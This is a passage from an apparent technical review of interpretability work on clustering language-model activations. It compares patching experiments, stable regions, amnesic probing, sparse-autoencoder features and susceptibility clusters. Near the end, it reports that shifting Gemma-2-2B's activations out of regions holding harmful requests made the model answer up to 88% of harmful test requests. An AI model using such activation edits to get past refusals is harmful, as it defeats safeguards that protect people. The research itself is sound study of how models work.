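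Checkpoints saved during training show a similar gap between what probes can read from activations and what matters for the loss. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each checkpoint, they trained probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, and measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the directions each probe relied on. The gradient shows how quickly the prediction loss changes when an activation moves slightly.

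On average, 16 random directions out of Pythia-1B's 2,048 would capture 0.8% of the squared gradient. If a probe's 16 directions capture 3.1%, four times as much, their score is log₂ 4 = 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the score of a control task with random labels and call the result Concept Energy. For part of speech, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of 143,000, then declined but stayed above zero, while probe performance usually kept rising. Nouns and verbs can therefore become easier to tell apart while the loss becomes relatively less sensitive to the difference.

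But a gradient describes only the effect of very small movements. If the output is flat around an activation and changes abruptly further away, the gradient will be close to zero even though a larger move would change the output. Testing for such a change requires moving the activation that far.

### Patching in a centroid

The 2026 clustering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this with cluster centroids. The author ran a prompt through the model as far as layer 20 and took the last token's activation, x. The replacement pointed from the dataset mean m in the direction of a chosen centroid c, at the distance x had been from the mean:

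x′ = m + ‖x − m‖ · c / ‖c‖

Here c is an average of centred activations, so it is already a direction away from the mean. The remaining layers then processed x′ instead of x. The author patched only this token, but later tokens could attend to what the remaining layers computed from it, so the change could affect the whole continuation.

One prompt ended with "import java". Without intervention, the model continued with ".io.InputStream" and more imports from Java's own packages. The author then patched in the centroid of a cluster that typically contains the token "org" in import lines, and the model continued with ".jboss.modules.ModuleIdentifier" and then "org.junit.Test", both from packages whose names begin with "org". Another prompt stopped mid-sentence after "was". When the author patched in the centroid for sentence-final full stops, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting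 a new sentence.

There are only these two cases, with no success rate, no count of the clusters or prompts tried, and no comparison with other centroids. The "org" case is still hard to explain as random damage, because ".jboss" is a very unlikely continuation of "import java". It shows that this centroid carried information that the later layers used.

That information may just be which token came last. If the cluster consists mostly of "org", its centroid is close to the activation "org" would have had, and the patch has much the same effect as typing "import org". This effect also can't be evidence about grammatical function, because "java" and "org" both serve to begin a package name in an import line.

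The full-stop patch is harder to interpret because it replaces a verb with a punctuation mark, changing spelling, word class and position in the sentence together. A better comparison would use a cluster of full stops from decimals such as "3.5". If patching in the decimal centroid made the model produce digits, while the sentence-final centroid made it produce a capital letter, the clusters would encode more than spelling.

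Other clustering methods also supply vectors for interventions. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses the average activation of each region as an intervention vector in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Stronger designs

A broader test replaces every activation in a layer with the centroid of its cluster and measures how much the model's loss rises. Suppose the loss is 3 in the intact model, 9 when every activation is replaced with the dataset mean, and 6 when each is replaced with its centroid. Using centroids instead of the mean then avoids (9 − 6) / (9 − 3), or half, of the increase in loss.

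Much of that recovery could come from word form, so we next test what the clusters add. We replace the activation of each "work" token with the average for "work" tokens in its cluster, and compare this with using the average for a random group of "work" tokens of equal number. The averages should come from other texts, because otherwise a group of one would return the original activation. Averaging will discard a lot even if the clusters are useful, since Houghton and colleagues found that more than half of the variation in activations was specific to the context.

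The test also needs a method that assigns every token to a cluster. If HDBSCAN leaves half the tokens unclustered and their activations stay unchanged, we can conclude little from a small loss, especially in a model like GPT-2 Large, where unclustered tokens receive most of the attention.

Another design tests the boundaries between clusters. For an activation x, we find one activation in the same cluster and one in a different cluster, at equal distances from x. We replace x with each in turn and compare how much the next-word probabilities change. If only distance matters, the two swaps should have the same effect on average. We should standardise the activations first so that a few dominant dimensions don't largely determine the distances.

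The most direct way to test whether the model uses grammatical clusters is to keep the word the same and change its function. In "Every morning they work", the next word might be "hard" or "in". If we replace the activation for "work" with the average from a cluster of its noun uses, words such as "is" and "was" should become more likely, provided the later layers use the difference. That average may also contain information about the words that usually precede the noun. We can reduce this problem by calculating the difference between noun and verb uses of other words, such as "walk" and "play", and adding it to the activation for "work". The effect may be weaker, because all words share only a small part of this difference.

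| Test | If later layers ignore the clusters | If they use only word form | If they use the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every activation with its centroid | No better than random groups | Better than random groups, but no better once we start from word averages | Better than random groups of the same word |
| Swap at equal distance | Same change within and between clusters | Larger change between clusters, until spelling is matched | Larger change between clusters even with the same spelling |
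| Patch "work" from verb to noun | No change | No change | Words that follow nouns become likelier |

The table assumes that no other part of the network holds the same information. As the subject-tracking heads show, finding no change in one place is weaker evidence than finding a change.

### Stable regions and their edges

If clusters matter as units, moving an activation around inside one should change little, while crossing its edge should change a lot. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a pattern of this kind without using a clustering algorithm. They took the last-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, and patched in mixtures of the two:

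A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

For each mixture, they measured how far the model's final vector had moved from its position with A. For some pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the vector barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. For pairs they considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly. They concluded that similar prompts share a stable region and dissimilar ones lie in different regions.

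They describe the regions as semantic, but the model's next-token predictions explain the examples at least as well. One of the dissimilar pairs ends in "call her" and "call him". The two pronouns are close in meaning, but "her" can also be a possessive. The model's top prediction was "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", which fits the prediction account of clustering. But there were only six hand-written pairs, and the two prompts in each pair ended in different tokens, so every move between them also changed the word form.

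The jump itself is better established. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, it became sharper as the models grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and as training progressed. In models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts shrank in larger Qwen2 models, perhaps because more capable models distinguish similar prompts more finely. If so, one broad cluster could span more stable regions in a larger model.

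Later work confirms the flat areas in newer models, including a Gemma model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation at layer 2 without changing its length, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the output crossed a threshold. They rotated it towards either a single concept direction or a mixture of two, and calculated each concept direction from pairs of prompts that differed in a property such as gender, sentiment or verb tense.

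If the model responded only to the size of the change, mixtures would behave like single directions, and the edge of the flat area would be an ellipse, with an exponent of 2. Random directions gave an exponent of about 2, and concept directions gave about 2.3. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 puts the edge only about 5% further away for an even mixture than for either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle (2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05). The pattern held in all six models, so concepts do seem to have special directions, but the effect is small. Verb tense was also one of the few grammatical concepts tested.

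Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space between activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They traced a circle through two activations, passed points on the circle through several layers and measured how fast the output changed from point to point. The output changed slowly around each natural activation and quickly between them, and they call the slow areas basins. Pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally shared a single basin.

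Two random tokens usually fell in different basins, but this could happen whether a basin is as broad as a part of speech or as narrow as a single word. Even with only 50 equal basins, two random tokens would share one just 2% of the time.

For languages, the basins are clearly broad. Finlayson and colleagues calculated centroids for English and Chinese Wikipedia text at layer 16 of Llama and added the difference between them to English activations. They then counted the next tokens over 10,000 positions in other English Wikipedia text:

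| Strength of the push | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The centroid difference as it is | 59% | 17% |
| One strength for all tokens, tuned in advance | 68% | 11% |
| Set for each token to reach the neighbouring basin | 69% | 11% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language. On web text, the Chinese share was 75% with the tuned strength and 78% when the strength was set for each token. This experiment has the success rates and comparisons that the Qwen2.5 patching lacks. It shows that the difference between two centroids can change the output reliably, though the basins add only a little. Languages differ in spelling, vocabulary and grammar at once, so this result doesn't show that clusters for parts of speech or word senses would work the same way.

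None of these experiments checked whether the edges of stable regions coincide with the edges of clusters. To test this, we could move from one activation to another and record where the nearest centroid changes and where the output jumps. Finding both near the middle would prove little, because symmetry alone would put them there on average. A better test would use pairs where the starting activation is close to the edge of its cluster, so that the nearest centroid changes early. If the output also jumps early in those pairs, that would suggest the later layers respond differently on either side of the cluster boundary.

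### Merging tokens into words and phrases

A phrase could act as a unit in the model even if no cluster corresponds to it. *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) uses Constituent-Aware Pooling to test whether models treat words and phrases as units. At a chosen layer, the method merges the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector, and the remaining layers process the shorter sequence. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit, merging should do little harm to its performance.

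They report results for eight models, although their setup lists nine, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8B. The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym, or give a more general term. They tested each model only on items it had answered correctly before merging. The table shows how much accuracy on the definition task fell when they averaged the pieces of each word at each of four depths in the network.

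| Model | 1% depth | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 9% | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3B | 12% | 9% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 24% | 16% | 31% | 11% |
| Llama3-8B | 25% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

Merging whole phrases identified by a parser sharply reduced performance on the synonym and general-term tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models compose phrases across the network rather than at any particular layer.

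The recovery with depth is partly mechanical, because a later merge leaves fewer layers to use the merged vectors, and after the last layer there is no attention left to use them. A loss from merging shows that later layers use differences between the tokens of a phrase, but it doesn't prove that the model has yet to compose the phrase. The model may already have a vector for "large body of water" and still need to attend to "large" separately.

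Keeping only the last token's vector is a more specific test, because in a left-to-right model no earlier token can represent the whole unit. When the units were words, Llama3-8B lost about 95% of its accuracy at a quarter of the depth and 60% at three quarters, while GPT2-large lost only 19% and 6%. The Llama figures may exaggerate the problem. Finlayson and colleagues always keep the start-of-text token in place because Llama behaves strangely without it, and if pooling ever discards that token's vector, that could explain much of the loss.

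Fine-tuned versions of three models got between 67% and 92% right when the pieces of each word were merged at a quarter of the depth, but only 24% to 39% when random groups of tokens were merged there. Merging the pieces of a word is therefore less harmful than merging arbitrary tokens. But pieces of a word are also neighbours, so a stricter control would merge neighbouring tokens from different words. Aljaafari and colleagues report controls only for words, so we can't tell from them whether phrases have any special status.

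They also conclude that larger models are more fragile. At a quarter of the depth, accuracy fell by 10% in Qwen-1.5B and 14% in Qwen-3B. But the 3B Llama model was more vulnerable than the 8B one, so the evidence for a general effect of size is weak.

### Removing grammatical information

Researchers can also erase a property from the activations, rather than move an activation to another cluster, and check whether the model's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to read a property from the last layer, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

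The table gives the results for masked words, which BERT has to guess from context. Without any removal, it guessed 57% to 58% correctly.

| Property removed | Readable before removal | Most common label | Words guessed after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Fine part of speech | 78% | 13% | 6% | 25% |
| Broad part of speech | 84% | 32% | 33% | 55% |
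| Named entity | 91% | 86% | 48% | 57% |
| Start of phrase | 86% | 59% | 57% | 57% |
| End of phrase | 83% | 59% | 56% | 57% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of readable information that the model barely uses for its output. They were about as easy to read as broad parts of speech, but erasing them lowered performance by only one or two points. Erasing them mattered somewhat more in the middle layers, so the model may have finished using them before the last layer. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because the procedure removed up to 820 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which left BERT no information to use.

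Part of speech mattered most for function words. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad part-of-speech tags, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs where "and" or "of" belonged. Dalvi and colleagues left determiners and other function words out of their study of BERT's clusters, so their sample lacked the words for which part of speech mattered most.

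A property can be easiest to read in one layer but matter most in another. Broad part of speech was easiest to read in BERT's last layers, but removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

The losses in the table are large partly because the removal method is crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments with gentler methods. For each tag, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other tokens to the average activation of tokens with that tag. LEACE removes all linear information about the tags while disturbing the activations less. The table gives accuracy after removal for unmasked words, with the random control in brackets. BERT scored 94% before removal.

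| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
| Mean projection | 79% (94%) | 65% (94%) | 87% (94%) |
| LEACE | 87% (94%) | 71% (94%) | 90% (94%) |

With the older method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so the results gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. The newer methods caused much smaller losses, but random removal of the same size had almost no effect, which is better evidence that the last step of prediction uses grammatical information. The task is easy, though, because BERT can see the word and mostly has to reproduce it. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report the same conclusions for masked words.

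Mean projection could also test clusters directly by using cluster centroids instead of tag averages. If erasing the clusters' directions hurts BERT's predictions of function words as much as erasing the tags' directions does, the clusters capture the grammatical information that BERT uses.

Evidence of this kind is scarcer for newer models. Acevedo and colleagues removed syntactic centroids from DeepSeek-V3's sentence vectors, but they tested what remained in the vectors, not what the model then predicted. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) switched off the 1% of units that responded most to syntax in seven models, then tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. The drop in average accuracy ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 21 points in a Gemma model. The study switched off units rather than clusters,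 but the range suggests that a result from one model family may not hold in another.

### Unnatural vectors and mixed properties

A centroid is an average, and the model may never produce a vector quite like it. If inserting one changes the output, the cause could be that the vector is unusual rather than the category it represents. Finlayson and colleagues show that this is a real concern. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones tended to shrink as they passed through a layer, while natural ones grew. At the layers where this difference was clearest, growth alone distinguished natural from artificial activations almost perfectly.

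Artificial activations also came to behave more like natural ones over the following layers. This could help a centroid patch by moving an average of many "org" tokens towards a typical "org". It could also hide the patch's effect, because the layers may undo a small change before it reaches the output. The Qwen2.5 experiment kept the usual distance from the mean, which corrects the vector's size but not its direction. A simple check is to patch in a real activation from near the centroid. If it has the same effect as the centroid, the effect probably isn't due to the centroid being artificial.

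Even with real activations, every patch changes many properties at once. The "org" centroid, for example, carries the token's spelling, the Java context, the position in an import line and the dot that usually follows. Patching between clusters that share most of these properties narrows down which one caused a change in the output, and so does scoring the output in more than one way. If patching in the noun centroid for "work" makes "is" and "was" more likely, that suggests the cluster carries grammatical function. If words about offices and salaries also become more likely, the patch has changed the topic too.

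## Clusters compared with directions, and what a mapping would explain

A patch changes many properties at once because every activation carries many properties. Interpretability researchers usually explain this by describing an activation as a sum of contributions, one for each property. If this is right, clustering mostly groups activations by the properties with the largest contributions, and a cluster's label leaves out the rest.

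### An activation as a sum of features

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write this assumption as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The term b is a constant offset. Each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, such as "plural" or "about finance", and each f is that feature's strength in this activation, which is zero or greater. For any one token, most strengths are zero. SAEs estimate the directions and strengths from the activations alone.

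Suppose activations have only two entries. The first is 3 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones. The second is 1 in texts about finance and 0 in texts about rivers. If the four combinations are equally common, k-means gives these results:

| Number of clusters | What the clusters contain | Average squared distance to the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 2.5 |
| 2 | Singular; plural | 0.25 |
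| 3 | Singular; plural in finance; plural in river texts (or the reverse) | 0.125 |
| 4 | All four combinations | 0 |

With two clusters, each contains an even mix of topics, so knowing a noun's cluster doesn't help predict its topic, even though the second entry gives the topic exactly. The label "plural nouns" is correct but describes only the largest property. With three clusters, the model appears to distinguish topics only for plural nouns, when it also does so for singular ones.

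Four clusters recover every combination, but this approach doesn't scale. With m independent yes-or-no features, there are 2^m combinations, so ten features need 1,024 clusters and twenty need over a million. Describing the same activations with directions takes only one direction per feature. Real text has fewer than 2^m combinations, because a comma has no tense and a verb has no nationality, but the number still grows quickly as features are added.

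Rumbelow shows the effect in Gemma-2-2B with 300 short texts such as "40 (blue) red", each containing a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. At a coarse setting, the activations of the last token formed three regions, one for each final colour. These are lexical clusters, because the final colour is the last token. With seven regions, the clusters almost perfectly matched the six pairs of colours (an adjusted Rand index of 0.99). In a version where yellow never came last, yellow had no region of its own and only split the red and blue regions in two.

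Grammar may present the same problem as the bracketed colour. A token's grammatical role always occurs together with a word, and Houghton and colleagues found that the word accounts for much more of the variation than the role does. A fine clustering could then put the noun and verb uses of "work" in separate clusters, and a judge could still label both "work". Rumbelow suggests asking how a region differs from its neighbours instead of what its members share, but leaves this for future work.

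### Where single directions fall short

When an activation is a sum of feature directions, it can be unclear which features produced it. For example, if three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone. A model with more features than dimensions can't avoid some overlap of this kind, so *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats representing features as a sum and recovering them from it as separate questions.

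The directions an SAE learns depend partly on its random initialization. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine SAEs trained on the same layer of a small Pythia model from different random initializations. About 35% of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. Directions therefore need the same stability checks as clusters.

Some properties also don't lie along a line. Suppose the days of the week sit evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along Monday's direction, so their values along it don't distinguish them. Two directions are enough to locate every day, but neither has a meaning by itself.

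*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases of this kind, including circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and spirals for numbers in addition problems. These contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature has its own direction. The weak form, that some features do, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about directions is testable only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature.

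How well a probe detects a feature can depend on how researchers define the feature. One model in the survey was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62% to 75% of the time, but they could tell "mine" from "yours" 99% of the time. Clusters may similarly fail to match a set of tags because the model divides words up differently from the people who designed the tags.

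Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves for ages, temperatures, days and colours at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation from the centroid for "Wednesday" towards the one for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually. They generalise the sum so that each property contributes a point on a curve or surface:

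x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on the i-th curve or surface, and fᵢ maps that position to a point in activation space. If every curve is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the original sum. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working model and don't claim that real networks follow it.

Clustering also handles curves poorly. K-means cuts a circle into arcs, and the cuts are arbitrary if the property is continuous, like temperature. SAEs often split curves in a similar way, with each feature covering one stretch. A cluster for "cold" would then be one piece of a larger structure that is visible only when neighbouring clusters are viewed together.

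A compromise is to give each cluster its own directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe an activation as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that apply only in that region, and z gives the position along them. They fitted between 1,000 and 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One narrow region contains the token "National". Moving along its directions favours words about sport, government committees or historic registers, so the region captures the word and the directions capture its use. In general, variation within narrow regions was more often syntactic, and variation within broad ones more often semantic.

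Shafran and colleagues tested how well parts of this description could isolate information that changes the model's answers. In Gemma, the centres alone did as well as the full description for the continent, country or language associated with a place. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions, so a list of clusters would miss most of what matters for that task.

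### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow uses exemplar partitioning to test how useful clusters can be without decomposing activations into features. The method applies a version of the Leaders algorithm to activations that are centred and scaled to length 1. A real activation, called the exemplar, represents each region, and an activation too far from every exemplar starts a new region. The process stops when a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no new region.

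Exemplars stay fixed. Rumbelow found that with running averages in place of fixed exemplars, some clusters often drifted towards the overall mean and absorbed most of the data. The threshold is a percentile of the distances between sampled activations. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the tenth percentile gave 203 regions and the first percentile gave 20,295.

As with Leaders, the regions depend on the order of the data. With tokens at 0, 1 and 2 and a threshold of 1.5, starting at 0 gives two regions, because 2 is too far from 0, while starting at 1 gives only one. Across five orders of the real data, large, tight regions were the most reproducible. In the fifth of regions predicted to be most stable, based on size and tightness, the average directions of matched regions had a mean cosine of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the fifth predicted to be least stable.

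Some regions seem to group tokens by meaning or grammatical role. An earlier version of Rumbelow's paper shows one region with "intended", "supposed" and "designed", and another with mostly prepositions. A third contains "began", "started" and "begun", but also "ArgsConstructor", a name from program code.

The main benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as biographical information about a person. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the best region in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, then tested that region on 72 new texts. The score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

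| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on labelled activations | 0.946 |
| Exemplar partitioning, using region averages | 0.937 |
| Classifier that sees only which words a text contains | 0.931 |
| Best SAE feature for each concept | 0.911 |
| Exemplar partitioning, using the exemplars | 0.832 |

Regions can compete with SAE features as detectors. But the word-based classifier does almost as well as the best regions, so this benchmark is weak evidence that the regions capture anything beyond vocabulary. Performance also depends heavily on which vector represents a region, as the gap between 0.937 and 0.832 shows.

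Regions and SAE features rarely pick out the same tokens. Rumbelow compared up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens for each region and each feature, and counted a match if more than half overlapped. About 20% of regions had a matching SAE feature when there were 203 regions, and 11% did when there were 20,295. Even with the larger set, only 7% of SAE features had a matching region. The test covers only the highest-scoring tokens, so it doesn't show that either method misses the other's concepts.

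The sum account predicts low overlap, because a region contains tokens with a similar combination of features, while an SAE feature is meant to be one part of that combination. Tokens that share a combination are alike in more ways than tokens that share only one feature, which may be part of why the judge in the Qwen2.5 decoy test recognised clusters more easily than SAE features.

### SAE features that fire together

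SAE features also form groups, so the contrast between clusters and directions is less sharp than it sounds. In a LessWrong post on work from a 2024 summer programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of features fire on the same token. For each pair, they divided the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does. They linked pairs with high scores and removed weak links until no group had more than 200 features.

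One group of features in Gemma-2-2B activates on "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature activates every time, while others activate on "one of", "some of" or "all of". "Many of" activates the "some" feature more strongly than the "all" feature, and "almost all of" does the reverse. The relative strengths of the features therefore indicate the quantity, which a researcher would miss by examining them one at a time. Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable groups, so we can't infer from this example how common such groups are.

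In GPT-2 small, the groups became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew from 768 to 49,152 features. Clarke and colleagues took this as a sign that finer features fire more independently. Another possible explanation is that a large SAE has room to give a phrase like "many of" its own feature. Its features would then start to resemble clusters, with one for each common combination.

Features also group by topic. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counted two features as occurring together if both fired within the same 256 tokens. Features that often occurred together, such as those for mathematics and code, also tended to have similar directions. Because the features need not fire on the same token, these groups are better evidence about passages than about the role of any particular word.

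Bolik and colleagues tested whether features add up as the formula suggests. If "shovel" activates a set of features in "This is a shovel", it should activate the same features in "This is a yellow shovel", plus something for the colour. They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, and found that some of the noun's original features switched off. In artificial data made from known directions, sufficiently large SAEs did keep the original features. Either real activations are not simple sums, or SAEs recover the parts less reliably from them.

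### Grouping tokens by response

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) clusters tokens by how the model's prediction of each token responds to small changes in the weights, rather than by their activations.

They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights. For each attention head C, they track a quantity φ tied to that head, and for each token y after a context x, they track the loss ℓ, which is high when the model gives y a low probability. The token's susceptibility for that head is

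χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average loss over all text. Suppose φ is −1, 0 and 1 in three altered versions, and ℓ − L is 2, 0 and −2. The covariance is −4/3, so the susceptibility is 4/3. If ℓ − L is the same in all three, the susceptibility is 0. The values for all the heads form the token's susceptibility vector.

An activation cluster describes the model's state after reading a token, whereas a susceptibility cluster describes how the model came to predict it. Two tokens can have similar susceptibility vectors and very different activations if the same heads affect the prediction of both. One activation can also correspond to different susceptibility vectors. For example, the next token after "Every morning they work" could be "hard" or "in". In a left-to-right model, the activation at "work" is the same in both cases, but "hard" and "in" have separate losses and can have different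 susceptibility vectors.

Gordon and colleagues computed 780,000 vectors for Pythia-14M, a very small model, using 60,000 tokens from each of 13 kinds of text. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and searched for sets with few links to the outside. The search rejected much of the dense centre of the data, so the 510 clusters it found don't cover everything. They include:

| Kind of pattern | Example |
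|---|---|
| Grammar | "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject |
| Meaning | Months and seasons |
| Use of punctuation | Quotation marks that open a quotation, separate from those that close one |
| Mathematics | Names of variables after a multiplication sign |
| Code | The name inside a closing HTML tag |

Many clusters separate uses of the same token. An opening bracket falls into one cluster in "f(x)" and another in "(a)" at the start of a list item, so spelling can't explain the split, but the previous token might. For example, the variables in the mathematics cluster all follow a multiplication sign, so "tokens after a multiplication sign" describes the cluster as well as "variables" does.

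Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched an SAE feature from the larger Pythia-70M. A feature counted as a match if it fired unusually strongly on the cluster's tokens and weakly on those of other clusters. Some clusters contain only one token, such as the opening bracket, and a feature that responds to that token's spelling could match them. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several SAE features can fire on one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster.

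According to the theory in the same paper, each susceptibility vector is itself a weighted sum of the model's responses to many patterns in the data. A cluster forms when its members share a dominant pattern, so weaker patterns can disappear from the clusters, just as topic does in the two-cluster example.

### What a validated mapping would explain

Suppose clusters at layer 8 of a model pass every test so far. They are stable, they separate noun and verb uses of the same word, an untrained model lacks them, and patching between them changes the predictions as expected. We could then describe the model's state at that layer coarsely, for example as "this token is in the noun cluster". *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* uses this kind of description, sorting its 64 clusters into 12 groups and recording which group comes before and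 after each run of tokens, so a text becomes a sequence of states. With 64 clusters, each token's state takes at most 6 bits to record, so the description leaves out nearly everything else in the activation.

With the mapping, researchers could also predict the effect of replacing one activation with another. In the example with number and topic, suppose the activation of a plural noun in a finance text is replaced with that of a plural noun in a river text. "Are" should remain more likely than "is", while words about money should become less likely. The prediction covers only the property the cluster has been shown to carry, so two activations being in the plural cluster is no reason to expect the same topic, tone or next word.

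The mapping would not reveal the algorithm that put the token in its cluster. Two models could each have one cluster for contexts that need a plural verb and another for contexts that need a singular one. One model finds the subject of the sentence, and the other copies the number of the nearest noun. After "The keys", both models' activations are in the plural cluster. After "The keys to the cabinet", the first model's activation is still in the plural cluster, but the second's is in the singular one. If such sentences are rare in the sample, the two models will have nearly identical mappings. Even where the models agree, the clusters don't show which attention heads moved the information or what they computed from it.

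A category can affect a model's output more at a layer where its clusters are less distinct. Rumbelow clustered the activations of harmful and harmless requests in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The two kinds separated most cleanly at layer 18, where 99% of the harmful requests fell in regions with no harmless ones. Moving activations out of the harmful regions at that layer made the model answer 22% of the harmful test requests, while the same change at layer 14 made it answer 88%.

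The number of clusters is a poor guide to whether two models share a structure. Rumbelow ran the same analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at the layers that best separated the requests, the totals were almost equal:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 162 | 161 |
| Regions with only harmful requests | 37, averaging 31.5 requests | 91, averaging 12.9 |
| Regions with only harmless requests | 119, averaging 9.6 requests | 68, averaging 17.2 |

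Harmful requests formed a few large groups in Gemma and harmless ones formed many small groups, while Llama showed the opposite pattern. Models with different numbers of clusters can still share structure. Gordon and colleagues found only 241 to 358 clusters in larger Pythia models, but the clusters from Pythia-14M remained much more cohesive in those models than random groups.

Comparing the regions' members is more informative. Rumbelow took the request behind each Gemma exemplar, found its region in Llama, and then looked up that region's exemplar request in Gemma. For 25 of the 37 harmful Gemma regions, this led back to the starting region, compared with about 3 when the requests were paired at random. The two models therefore group harmful requests in partly the same way, even though they divide them into very different numbers of regions.

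## A complete test for the clusters inside one text

Nearly all the evidence on linguistic roles comes from corpus clusters, and no published study seems to have systematically compared the clusters within a single text with a grammatical analysis of that text. The test proposed here combines published methods to make that comparison.

### What the July 2026 posts checked

*Part 1* of the LessWrong series announces about ten posts, each matching a phase of the project's code repository. No sequel testing the clusters' linguistic content appears to have come out by early October 2026. The code shown in *Part 1* sorts tokens by spelling and by a list of punctuation marks and special markers, without a tagger or parser.

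*Part 1* comes closest to testing content when it looks at nearest neighbours. Each token points to the token most similar to it, and following these pointers always ends in a loop. Because cosine similarity is symmetric, every loop is a pair of tokens, apart from exact ties. The paper labels a loop "duplicate" if its tokens have the same spelling and "semantic" if they have different ones, and it reports that the stable loops are mostly semantic. By this definition, "river" and a comma would be a semantic pair, as would about 99% of random token pairs in ordinary English prose. The result therefore shows that most stable pairs aren't repetitions, but not what their tokens have in common.

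*Part 1* also reports that HDBSCAN finds coherent groups reproducibly. But repeat runs should agree whatever the groups contain, because the same weights and text give the same activations and HDBSCAN has no random step.

Agreement between different texts would be more informative. In ALBERT, the share of very similar token pairs levels off at about the same layer for every text, and *Part 1* concludes that the weights, not the prompt, drive the clustering. But this result is about when clusters form, so grammar or meaning could still determine which tokens join which cluster. In the larger GPT-2 models, even the timing varied with the text.

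The closest published evidence on content comes from *Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026). It takes the last-layer vectors of one text, removes tokens classed as non-semantic, and builds a tree by repeatedly merging the two groups that contain the most similar pair of tokens. Most compounds, phrases and collocations (words that habitually occur together) are on neighbouring branches, and some pronouns are next to the entities they refer to. The paper presents these results as tree diagrams, with no score or shuffled baseline. Words in a compound are also next to each other in the text, so the trees may partly reflect position.

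### Six relations between two tokens

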